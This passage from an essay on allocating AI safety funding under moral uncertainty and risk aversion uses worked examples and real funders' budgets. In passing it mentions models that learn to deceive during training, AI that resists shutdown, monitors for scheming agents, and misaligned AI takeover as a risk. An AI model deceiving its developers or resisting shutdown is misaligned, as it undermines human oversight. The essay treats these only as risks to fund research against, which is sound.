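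Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's risk attitudes, except perhaps for legal proxies and elected representatives. That exception may cover a public body such as UK AISI, which spends taxes under an elected government. Thoma adds that a state may have a duty to stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, which could include their ideas about risk. But she finds deference more plausible for a proxy making a choice that would normally be the patient's than for an official setting policy. Zhou (2026) argues in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* that, for medical uses of AI, only deference is appropriate when patients' risk attitudes are known.

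Governments often don't defer to people's own attitudes to risk. Health economists commonly add up expected years of life, adjusted for quality, which is risk-neutral whatever patients prefer. A public funder would need a better reason than personal temperament to depart from risk neutrality, and could survey the public about risk before doing so. A private donor doesn't represent anyone else and so has more freedom, but still shouldn't fund work that might expose people to serious new dangers without their consent.

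### Uncertainty about the rule itself

A funder may also be unsure which decision rule is right. The best-known proposal for handling moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory. The funder averages this across theories, weighting each theory by their confidence in it, and chooses the option with the highest average.

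*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) illustrates this with a white lie. Someone is two thirds confident in utilitarianism, under which lying is slightly better than telling the truth (2 against 1), and one third confident in Kant's ethics, under which lying is much worse (−100 against 10). Weighted by confidence, telling the truth scores 4 and lying scores −32, so they should tell the truth, although they think utilitarianism is more likely to be right.

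But a theory with large enough stakes can outweigh any amount of confidence in the others. In another of Baker's cases, someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory that scores one option at 10 and another at 5. The remaining 0.001% goes to an extreme theory that scores them at 5 and a million. Weighted by confidence, the options average about 10 and 15, so the extreme theory determines the choice. Such theories are easy to construct, because multiplying any theory's stakes by a million produces a new theory that ranks the options the same way, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against the new one.

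Weighting for risk doesn't help, because large enough stakes will offset any weight above zero, however small. A ceiling on the stakes helps, but it hides real differences between stakes above the ceiling. Baker shows that with a ceiling of 100, a 51% chance that 10,000 is at stake counts for more than a 49% chance that 100,000 is, because both amounts are treated as 100.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, applies similar reasoning to attitudes towards risk and concludes that anyone unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like a fanatic. Suppose you are unsure whether there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Ten billion units of value if there is no limit seem better than 50,000 units if there is one. A fanatic would swap the ten billion for a tiny chance of infinite value, so that chance must also be better than the 50,000. A commenter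 objects that this treats value as something we can count. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument requires only a few comparisons between views, not a common unit. But someone who accepts a limit is likely to dispute those comparisons, so the argument won't persuade everyone who has doubts about fanaticism.

### Averaging, sharing and bargaining

The foundation has an even more basic problem, because its rules don't all measure the same thing. Suppose it divides its confidence among three of them (the percentages are invented):

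| Rule | Confidence | Takeover prevention | Moderate-harm reduction | Suffering prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected gain | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Best lowest estimate of the gain | 30% | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Largest cut in the chance of astronomical suffering (points) | 20% | −0.011 | 0 | 0.2 |

To average the scores, the foundation must decide how many units of utility a percentage point in the bottom row is worth. At 1 unit, moderate-harm reduction scores highest with 0.42, against 0.28 for takeover prevention and 0.14 for suffering prevention. Above 8 units, suffering prevention scores highest. At 1,000 units, it does so even if the foundation's confidence in the bottom row's rule is just over 0.2%.

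Normalising removes this choice by rescaling each rule's scores so that they vary equally. In the example, moderate-harm reduction then wins easily. But normalising ignores how much is at stake. Baker imagines somebody torn between Peter Singer's demanding ethics of giving and Dudeism, a mock religion that recommends taking it easy. After normalising, a person equally confident in both would have to give Dudeism's case for bowling as much weight as Singer's case for famine relief.

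The foundation could instead divide the money among the rules. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split a donation according to their confidence in the theories behind each. The foundation would then give £5 million to takeover prevention, £3 million to moderate-harm reduction and £2 million to suffering prevention. This method needs no exchange rate between rules, and a rule's share doesn't increase if it assigns higher stakes to the choice.

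Sharing fails when the projects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is undecided between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she funds fertility treatment and contraception equally, she achieves nothing, although buying malaria nets would have been better under both theories. The foundation's teams interfere with each other much less. If effects are proportional to spending, half the takeover budget adds about 0.006 points to the chance of astronomical suffering, while the suffering-prevention share removes 0.04.

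To deal with cases like the malaria nets, Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend treating the choice as a negotiation among imaginary representatives of the theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a formula for this, the Nash bargaining solution. It takes each representative's gain over what would happen without a deal, raises it to the power of the confidence in that theory, and picks the option with the largest product:

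(first gain)^0.5 × (second gain)^0.3 × (third gain)^0.2

If no deal means no grant, the formula gives £7.5 million to moderate-harm reduction, £2.5 million to suffering prevention and nothing to takeover prevention. Takeover prevention gets nothing because both of the less trusted rules count it as harmful. But if no deal means each representative spends its own share, no other division would be acceptable to all three, and the money stays at £5 million, £3 million and £2 million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that it is unclear what "no deal" should mean, since nobody is really negotiating. Their model also assumes that every theory maximises expected utility, so using it with a worst-case rule, as this example does, goes beyond its assumptions. They say averaging has the same limitation.

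For a foundation, dividing the money looks like the most practical choice, provided it checks that the projects don't undo each other. A researcher choosing one job can't split their work this way. They could follow the rule they trust most, which here means joining the takeover team, but that would ignore how poorly that choice scores under the other rules.

Funders can also be unsure whether to average, share or bargain, which can lead to a regress. Baker mentions that one could stop it by holding that people ought to follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know what it is. That may be true, but it doesn't help a foundation that doesn't know the correct theory decide what to fund.

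## Turning a ranking into a division of money and time

Doubt about which rule is right is one reason to divide a budget, but a foundation that fully trusts a single rule may also need to split its money, because the best use of the first million pounds isn't always the best use of the tenth.

### When extra money achieves less

Suppose returns are constant, so that each million pounds a team receives achieves as much as the last. Each million pounds then raises expected value by 0.08 if spent on takeover prevention, 0.06 if spent on moderate-harm reduction and 0.02 if spent on suffering prevention. A foundation that maximises expected value therefore gives all ten million to the takeover team.

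Research rarely works like this, because a team tends to hire its best candidates and run its most promising experiments first. Suppose instead that a team's effect grows with the square root of its funding, so a quarter of the money buys half the effect. If x, y and z are the shares that go to takeover prevention, moderate-harm reduction and suffering prevention, the total gain is:

0.804√x + 0.6√y + 0.2√z

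At the best division, the last pound adds the same amount in every team, since otherwise the foundation could do better by moving a pound. What the last pound adds is proportional to the team's number in the formula divided by the square root of its share. The shares must therefore be proportional to the squares of those numbers, which add up to 1.046:

- takeover prevention: 0.804² = 0.646, or 62%;
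- moderate-harm reduction: 0.6² = 0.36, or 34%;
- suffering prevention: 0.2² = 0.04, or 4%.

This division gains 1.02, compared with 0.80 from giving everything to the takeover team. The shares depend heavily on the curve. With the square-root curve, doubling a team's money multiplies its effect by 1.41. If doubling multiplied the effect by 1.87, takeover prevention would get 95% of the money.

The square root also overstates the value of very small grants, because under it the first few pounds achieve the most. Suffering prevention's 4% is less than £400,000, which may not be enough to start a team. If the team needed more than about £1.5 million to do anything useful, the foundation should give it nothing.

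Expected value can also favour splitting when one project makes another more useful. Buchak cites Snowden's example of one charity that helps diagnose a disease and another that helps cure it. Similarly, a test that detects cruel models is more useful if somebody knows how to retrain them.

### Hedging between agendas

A risk-averse donor can have reason to split a gift even when returns are constant. In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 for two charities. Every $100 given to a charity does either 1 or 2 units of good, and the donor doesn't know which. If each charity has an even chance of being the more effective kind, the options compare as follows:

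| Choice | Expected value | Value with the squared risk function |
|---|---|---|
| All to one charity | 3 | 2.50 |
| Half to each, if they do well or badly together | 3 | 2.50 |
| Half to each, if their results are independent | 3 | 2.63 |
| Half to each, if one does well only when the other does badly | 3 | 3.00 |

Giving everything to one charity does 2 or 4 units of good. Splitting does 3 units whenever exactly one charity succeeds, which is certain in the last row. A risk-averse donor would even give up some expected value for this protection. If the second charity did only 1.5 units per $100 when it succeeded, splitting would have an expected value of 2.75. Its risk-weighted value would be 2.63, still above the 2.50 from backing the better charity alone.

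Such opposed results are common in research. Buchak mentions medical programmes based on different accounts of what causes Alzheimer's disease. In alignment, one team might assume that takeover would come from a single AI that deceives its developers, and another that it would come from many uncoordinated AIs. If exactly one of these assumptions is right, funding both teams is a hedge. Funding two teams that both study deception by a single AI would not provide that hedge, because the same discovery could make both teams' work irrelevant.

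The value of the hedge depends on what the foundation's risk attitude applies to. Suppose each hypothesis has an even chance of being right, and giving ten million pounds to the right team would cut extinction risk from 10% to 8%, while giving it to the wrong team would achieve nothing. With constant returns, backing one team cuts the risk by either 2 points or none, and backing both equally cuts it by 1 point for certain. But the overall chance of extinction is 9% either way. A funder with outcome risk aversion has no reason to prefer the split, because humanity either survives or doesn't, with no middling result like the 3 units of good in Buchak's example.

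Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, finds a similar limit in climate policy. Governments can try different rules on different polluters, but the results affect everyone on the planet.

The split does help a funder who values lowering the probability of extinction in itself and is averse to risk about the size of the reduction. With the squared function, the certain cut of 1 point is worth 1, while the gamble is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The split also helps an ambiguity-averse funder. If the first hypothesis could have any probability from 25% to 75%, backing only its team cuts extinction risk by an expected 0.5 to 1.5 points, but the split cuts it by 1 point whatever the probability.

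For the same reason, risk-weighted expected utility doesn't spread the money in the running example when returns are constant. The foundation's grants only move probability between four fixed outcomes, and under a convex risk function such as p², one large shift is worth more than several small ones. A funder with that function therefore gives everything to takeover prevention. This funder does spread the money when returns diminish. Compared with a risk-neutral funder's split under the square-root curve, takeover prevention's share rises from 62% to about 75%, moderate-harm reduction's falls to 17%, and suffering prevention's nearly doubles to 7%.

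### Which agendas fail together

Projects that look different can depend on the same assumption. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. According to their analysis, all three could fail if AI gets much more capable or does so in sudden jumps, if models learn to deceive early in training, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The three techniques share two other weaknesses, emergent misalignment and dangerous generalisation from training. Funding all three therefore gives little more protection against failure than funding one.

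A better pair is debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one weakness that the two clearly share, which is that either could produce a model that behaves well in training but dangerously elsewhere. Scientist AI, the agenda LawZero supports, avoids that problem, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform so much worse than ordinary models that companies won't want to use it. They call these theoretical judgements exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice. The pairings are therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what to fund.

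Combining safeguards can reduce risk much more if they have separate weaknesses. One safeguard with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Real safeguards are somewhere in between. If all the safeguards rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, for example, the risk can't fall below 5%, however many the funder supports.

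Even someone who is neutral about risk has reason to diversify, because methods that fail in different cases can cover more cases together. Suppose an existing method works in 80% of cases. A second method that works in 70% of cases adds nothing if the first already handles all of them. A method that works in only 30% of cases, but independently of the first, raises the total to 86%. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in familiar ways. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, draw a similar conclusion from immunology and cybersecurity. They recommend combining alignment methods with methods for detecting misalignment that work on different principles.

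### Splitting under worst-case rules

In the running example, a foundation that judges its options by their lowest expected gain puts all its money into moderate-harm reduction. With the ranges from the section on worst cases, this is the only option certain to do some good, so every pound moved away from it lowers the guaranteed gain.

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It summarises a finance paper by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, which found that an even split comes close to maximising the lowest expected value when all the options are highly and similarly ambiguous. Such results can differ partly because they depend on how many estimates can be badly wrong at once. The foundation's estimates can all be at their lowest together, so splitting gives no protection. If only one of the three could be badly wrong, an even split would expose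 only a third of the money to the error. The post also uses the result to argue against paralysis, since doing nothing should get only an equal share of the budget even if it is one of the equally ambiguous options.

Minimax regret splits the money more readily. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers a planner who must choose between two treatments for a population and knows only a range for each treatment's effect. If the ranges overlap and the planner can give different people different treatments, minimax regret always uses both, while maximin uses only one.

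In the running example, the largest regret is 1.61 from funding only moderate-harm reduction and 1.20 from funding only takeover prevention. Manski's formula divides the money so that the two possible losses become equal:

takeover prevention's share = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.20) = 57%

Moderate-harm reduction gets the other 43%, and the largest regret falls from 1.20 to 0.69. Suffering prevention gets nothing, because it can never do better than moderate-harm reduction.

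Splitting also makes the rule less sensitive to the ends of the ranges. If takeover prevention could cut extinction risk by at most 1.5 points instead of 2.5, a foundation that had to choose one team would switch to moderate-harm reduction. One that could split would reduce takeover prevention's share from 57% to 40%, which is a much more sensible response to a revised guess.

### Balancing the whole field

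So far the foundation has divided its money as if nobody else were funding the same work. Buchak gives three situations in which even a risk-averse donor should not split a gift:

- One charity insures against a danger that already exists. Suppose the world will be 3 units worse off in exactly the cases where the first charity does well and the second does badly. With the squared function, giving everything to the first scores 1.25, and splitting scores 0.75.
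- The world's total value is already so uncertain that the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the split. This requires the conditions of Tarsney's argument about background uncertainty.
- Other donors have already given at least $200 more to the first charity than to the second. The donor should then give the whole $200 to the second, because that does the most to balance what everyone gives.

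The third case is the most relevant to alignment funders. Suppose other funders have already given £30 million to takeover prevention and nothing to the other two teams, and the square-root curve continues beyond £10 million. The ideal division of the combined £40 million would give takeover prevention only about £25 million. The foundation should therefore give it nothing and bring the field's overall spending closer to the ideal by giving £9 million to moderate-harm reduction and £1 million to suffering prevention.

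*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) applies this idea to assumptions. At the time, industry researchers tended to assume that future AI would resemble current systems, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna considered the institute's controversial work useful partly for that reason. Krakovna limits the argument to reasonable assumptions, since an assumption with almost no chance of being true isn't worth much money, however few people work on it.

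The field won't necessarily become diverse just because many people choose separately. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *The Case for Betting on Long Shots* describes a study of drug development by Ashish Arora, Sharique Hasan and William Miles. They argue that firms that can run only one experiment crowd around the approach that looks safest, while those that can run several worry about failing in the same way twice. In 2007 and 2008, 44% of 18 small firms with a single Alzheimer's project targeted the protein beta-amyloid, compared with 33% of Pfizer's six projects. This is weak evidence, because the comparison would have reversed if one more of Pfizer's six projects had targeted beta-amyloid. The study also found that single-project firms were more likely to be the first to test an entirely new target.

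The reasoning behind the crowding is still a useful warning. Suppose one idea for preventing takeover has a 30% chance of being right, another has an independent 20% chance, and five researchers are enough to test either. If ten researchers all choose the likelier idea, they have a 30% chance of success. If five of them switch to the other, the chance that at least one idea works rises to 44%. The five who switch do more good than they would by staying, even though their idea is less likely to be right.

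A small donor can therefore diversify the field without splitting their own gifts. Snowden argues that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmakers rather than ordinary donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) takes a similar position in *Worldview Diversification*. It divides its own money partly because it expects to exhaust the best opportunities in any one area, but thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one.

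Coefficient Giving also argues that philanthropists can take more risk than investors because they have no equivalent of bankruptcy. This is a fair point about failed grants, but it doesn't apply to extinction, from which no one could recover. A foundation can accept that most of its grants will fail and still be very cautious about the combined risk to humanity.

Specialising requires some knowledge of what others are doing. If every small donor fills the same gap, the field will have too much money there and too little somewhere else. Pooling money is one solution. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that combines gifts and divides them among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, after modelling several attitudes to risk.

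### Researchers and time

A researcher usually has to choose one job. Manski illustrates the problem with an imaginary fatal disease called x-pox. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A patient can't hedge, but a health agency can give each treatment to half the population and be certain that half will survive. Manski thinks giving everyone the same treatment and hoping it works would also be reasonable. Researchers are in the patient's position, and the field as a whole is closer to the agency's. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm* makes a related distinction between the variety of methods one researcher uses and the variety of approaches across a field.

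Skill matters more to a researcher than to a foundation, which can hire whoever is best at each job. In the running example with constant returns, a risk-neutral researcher should choose moderate-harm reduction over takeover prevention if they would be at least 1.34 times as productive there, and suffering prevention if they would be at least about four times as productive. With the squared risk function, these thresholds become about 2.1 and 3.2. Differences this large between a person's best and second-best fields seem quite possible, so a researcher should spend at least as much effort on finding out what they are good at as on choosing a risk function. If the field's work were already divided 62%, 34% and 4%, and the square-root curve applied to people's work too, an extra year of average work would do equal good in all three areas, so researchers should choose between them by skill alone.

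Funders and researchers can also diversify over time by keeping their options open. Suppose takeover prevention is equally likely to gain 2.01 or lose 0.40, and a £1 million trial would reveal which. If the result is good, the foundation spends the remaining £9 million on takeover prevention and gains 1.81. If it is bad, the foundation spends the money on moderate-harm reduction and gains 0.54. The average is 1.17, compared with 0.80 from giving everything to takeover prevention immediately, even if the trial produces nothing but information. The trial is no longer worthwhile if the delay makes the remaining money nearly a third less effective, which could easily happen if powerful AI arrives soon. Few real trials would give such a clear answer.

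Evidence more often arrives gradually. Manski imagines a school district testing a summer programme that might raise the number of high-school grades its pupils complete. Pupils on the usual curriculum complete 2.7 grades on average, while the programme's average could at first be anything from 0 to 4. Under minimax regret, the district assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. As yearly results narrow the range, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. An alignment funder could revise its shares in the same way, although a team that prevents an AI takeover will never produce results as easy to count as completed grades.

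Some research is worth funding mainly as a reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of AI designed not to resist shutdown. Developers may not need it now, but if resistance becomes a serious problem, a tested alternative would be a great advantage. Researchers can build a similar reserve by learning skills that several agendas use. Someone who understands how models acquire their goals could move from takeover prevention to work on cruel personas without starting over.

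### Signs of a badly built portfolio

The clearest sign that a portfolio is poorly diversified is a single scenario in which most of its grants fail. To check for this, a funder can list what must be true for each grant to help, then see which grants would fail if each assumption were false. If eight out of ten grants would fail if people couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, the portfolio is much less diverse than it looks from the list of recipients.

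Another sign is that the funder pays very different prices for the same result. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that this can happen when a foundation gives each set of values a fixed budget. Suppose a funder spends £1 million from its suffering-prevention budget to remove 0.01 points of s-risk. In allocating its takeover-prevention budget, it rejects a project that would remove 0.03 points of s-risk and a little extinction risk for the same price, because a rival project would reduce extinction risk slightly more. Moving the £1 million from the suffering budget to the rejected project could remove more s-risk without giving up any work against takeover. Fixed budgets can still be a useful starting point if the people in charge of them are allowed to trade.

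A foundation that divides its money equally should also be able to say why it expects returns to diminish, or which risk the split protects against. If returns are constant, dividing the ten million equally among the three teams gains 0.53 in expected value, a third less than funding takeover prevention alone. With the square-root curve, the equal split gains 0.93, fairly close to the best possible 1.02.

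## What the rules say about actual portfolios

Actual alignment funding is closer to the foundation's first answer, which put everything into takeover prevention, than to the 62%, 34% and 4% split that suits diminishing returns. Most of the money with a clear purpose goes to preventing takeover and similar catastrophes, and very little goes explicitly to s-risks. Whether that is a mistake depends on the decision rule and on how one classifies the funding.

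### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, will get more than $70 million over two years.

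Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by an online grant platform, lists 13 funders. Its estimates of their 2026 giving add up to about $1.85 billion, but several are shaky. It estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, by extrapolating from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. The $200 million estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from a recruitment page that Longview later took down. The total also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another.

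The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. UK AISI and its partners put £27 million into the Alignment Project's first round. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000, one four-hundredth of the grant to Resolution, to complete its 2026 budget.

AI companies disclose some gifts to outside researchers. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's funding. Nvidia has promised UK researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants from a joint industry fund to 11 projects, including work on biological threats and monitors for scheming AI agents. None of these figures covers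 the companies' own safety teams, so they understate the field's total funding by an unknown amount.

### Sorting the money by harm

No funder publishes its spending broken down by extinction, astronomical suffering and moderate harm, so the table relies on each funder's stated aims. It lists money under a harm only if the funder says it mainly works on that harm, and lists the rest as unclear.

| Expected giving in 2026 | $ million | Main target |
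|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1,064 | Takeover, extinction and other catastrophes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | Unclear: biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview and the Astralis Foundation | 300 | Unclear: AI safety and governance in general |
| Macroscopic | up to 100 | Unclear: misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AIs |
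| Seven smaller funders | 138 | Unclear: mostly AI safety in general |
| Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing call | 10–30 | Moderate harm |

About 57% of this money is aimed mainly at takeover and other catastrophes and 1% at moderate harm, while the target of the other 42% is unclear. No row is entirely for s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk has no row because it mostly receives grants rather than making them. Its *Transparency* (2026) lists Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors, so some money in the top row pays for s-risk work, even if not much.

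The health and wellbeing call is the clearest example of funding for work on moderate harms. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes it as support for research and policy on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Work on AI-enabled coups is harder to classify, because a dictatorship that uses AI to hold power might leave a damaged future, or one so bad that it belongs in the bottom row of the running example. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for this work and for new subjects such as digital rights.

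Even the 57% is uncertain, because "catastrophe" includes disasters that would leave most people alive, and Coefficient Giving's billion consists of commitments, some of which cover several years. Sorting grant by grant would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to 89 organisations by what each organisation does. Of the $34.2 million total, it attributes at least $28.2 million to AI, counting only groups that clearly work mainly on AI, and at most $30.6 million, counting every group that does some AI work. That leaves 7% of the money in doubt even on the easy question of whether a grant concerns AI at all. Manifund's grant database, Trace, has a similar problem, since Manifund warns that AI assigned most of its cause labels and may have got them wrong.

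### What experts would fund

Surveys of experts offer a check on these priorities, although they rarely ask about the three harms separately. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas from a list of 105. Each specialist rated only areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave an area's "promise":

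| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

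The order of the top areas means little, because only three people rated the importance of the leading one, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Respondents' broader preference for practical testing and monitoring over theory is more credible, as is their high rating of research on interactions between AI systems. That rating gives some support to the subject of the Center on Long-Term Risk's bargaining work, though not to its particular approach.

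A funder can't use the survey to decide how to divide money between harms, because it counts anything that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion as severe. A project against extinction doesn't score higher because the harm it might prevent is larger. Multiplying importance by tractability doesn't give expected value, because neither scale measures a probability or a utility. The two-year limit also puts long shots at a disadvantage. Eight areas, including methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored well on importance but badly on tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these need larger, longer programmes.

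In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk rated whether each area of work should get more or less money, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Work against people seizing power with AI averaged +0.78, and work against takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. They therefore more likely scored takeover work low because they thought other work was more neglected than because takeover didn't concern them, though the question didn't make clear whether extra money for one area had to come from another. The organisers had also chosen the guests, and some guests had read memos arguing for work on human power grabs before they answered.

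Saeri and colleagues' study of 24 AI risks ranks dangers rather than research. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the five that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Most of these could do lasting damage without anyone losing control of an AI, so an expert who used the list to guide funding would probably want more than 1% of it to go to moderate harms.

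### The rules funders describe

Several funders describe their approach as something close to maximizing expected value. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund write in *Closing the LTFF* that they owe donors the greatest expected impact within the fund's scope. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises that the fund's successor will be "tolerant of failure". In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund calls its giving hits-based. It accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, which is the opposite of difference-making risk aversion.

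Manifund's example of a hit is a set of grants totalling $143,000 that launched the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received its $160 million. This shows that Manifund can find groups that bigger funders will back, but not yet that the research reduces any of the three harms. A funder who judges early grants by later grants may only be predicting other funders' tastes.

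Coefficient Giving divides its money among causes under worldview diversification, but within AI it wants to "bet big" where it has high conviction. One of its teams plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across earlier and later dates. Its spending reflects this mix. Its giving to global health and farmed animals is growing, and its announcement names four AI grants totaling $308 million, of which $240 million is for alignment and control research. The rest is for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that any agenda could use. If this kind of alignment research turned out to be a dead end, most of the $308 million would be wasted.

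The Center on Long-Term Risk says it works on worst-case risks, but this describes the outcomes it tries to prevent, not a worst-case rule for choosing projects. Its staff study how their persona and bargaining projects might backfire, and which developments would make it safe to go ahead. These checks would also make sense if they chose projects by expected value.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, a newer funding platform, use a different procedure. Evaluators rank the applications, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. This resembles dividing money among moral theories in proportion to one's confidence in each, but with evaluators in place of theories. In 2026 the fund also asked nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of good and harm was disputed. These organisations have no veto, so one objection doesn't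 settle the decision the way the worst case does under maximin.

### If other civilisations would use the resources

The running example assumes that nothing of value follows human extinction. But if other civilisations would eventually settle the parts of space that humanity could have reached, less value would be lost through extinction. A misaligned AI that spreads through space would also do more damage, by taking resources that others might have used well. A 2025 model estimates how these two effects would bear on four idealised agendas.

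In the model, S is the probability that a spacefaring civilisation starts from Earth, and a is the probability that it is aligned if it exists. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. If no civilisation starts from Earth, others use the resources and produce value C:

expected value = S × a + (1 − S) × C

The model assumes that others would recover 84% of the resources and use them 90% as well as humanity would, so C is about 75% of the value Earth's civilisation would be expected to produce. Both figures are extremely speculative guesses. The model's 80% range for how well others would use the resources runs from a quarter as well as humanity to twice as well.

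Per unit of probability moved, making Earth's civilisation aligned is then worth 1, and keeping a misaligned AI from spreading through space is worth C. Preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons is worth a − C, because others would have created some value with the resources. The model treats current AI safety work as an even mix of alignment work and extinction prevention, and gives it the average of their scores. It also assumes that probabilities near 50% are easier to move than those near 0 or 1, so it multiplies each value by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the agenda tries to change.

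In the optimistic case, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AI always leads to a spacefaring civilisation, and a misaligned one does so half the time. That makes S 0.75, a 0.667 and C 0.5, which gives:

- making the civilisation aligned: 1 × 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222;
- keeping a misaligned AI from spreading: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 56% of the top score.

The pessimistic case lowers the chance of alignment to 1%. As percentages of the top score, the results are:

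| Agenda | Optimistic, space otherwise empty | Optimistic, others use it | Pessimistic, space otherwise empty | Pessimistic, others use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make Earth's civilisation aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Even mix (current AI safety work) | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |
| Prevent nuclear and biological extinction | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Keep a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |

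Alignment ranks first throughout, while limiting a misaligned AI overtakes preventing nuclear and biological extinction. The gap between 56% and 19% is less meaningful because it comes from how the model compares effort. The model first applies the same change in overall probability to every agenda, then adjusts for difficulty. If equal effort instead multiplied the odds of each agenda's own target by the same factor, limiting a misaligned AI would score 37.5% in both cases.

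The model is risk-neutral and assigns misaligned futures a value of zero, which leaves out s-risks. Suppose instead that a misaligned civilisation is worth −0.5 (an invented figure) and that other civilisations run the same risk of misalignment. In the optimistic case, the score for limiting a misaligned AI then rises from 56% to about 66% of the top score. It reaches 38% even if space is otherwise empty, because an empty universe is now better than a misaligned one. The score for preventing nuclear and biological extinction falls from 14% to 7%.

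Aversion to bad states of the world also favours limiting a misaligned AI. With the original zero, the squared risk function and a guaranteed 0.5 from other civilisations, this intervention gets about two thirds of the top score, because it replaces the worst outcome with a middling one. The advantage disappears if other civilisations' use of the resources is all or nothing. Difference-making risk aversion, by contrast, would count against an intervention that does nothing unless alignment has already failed.

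### Ranking three portfolios

Suppose Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme, its health and wellbeing call, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic each receive another ten million pounds. Assume that the money has the effects in the running example and that returns are constant. The AI safety programme then counts as takeover prevention and the wellbeing call as moderate-harm reduction. Macroscopic's three stated priorities in AI are misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AIs. Assume that it splits the money equally among them, and that work on misuse counts as moderate-harm reduction and the other two as suffering prevention.

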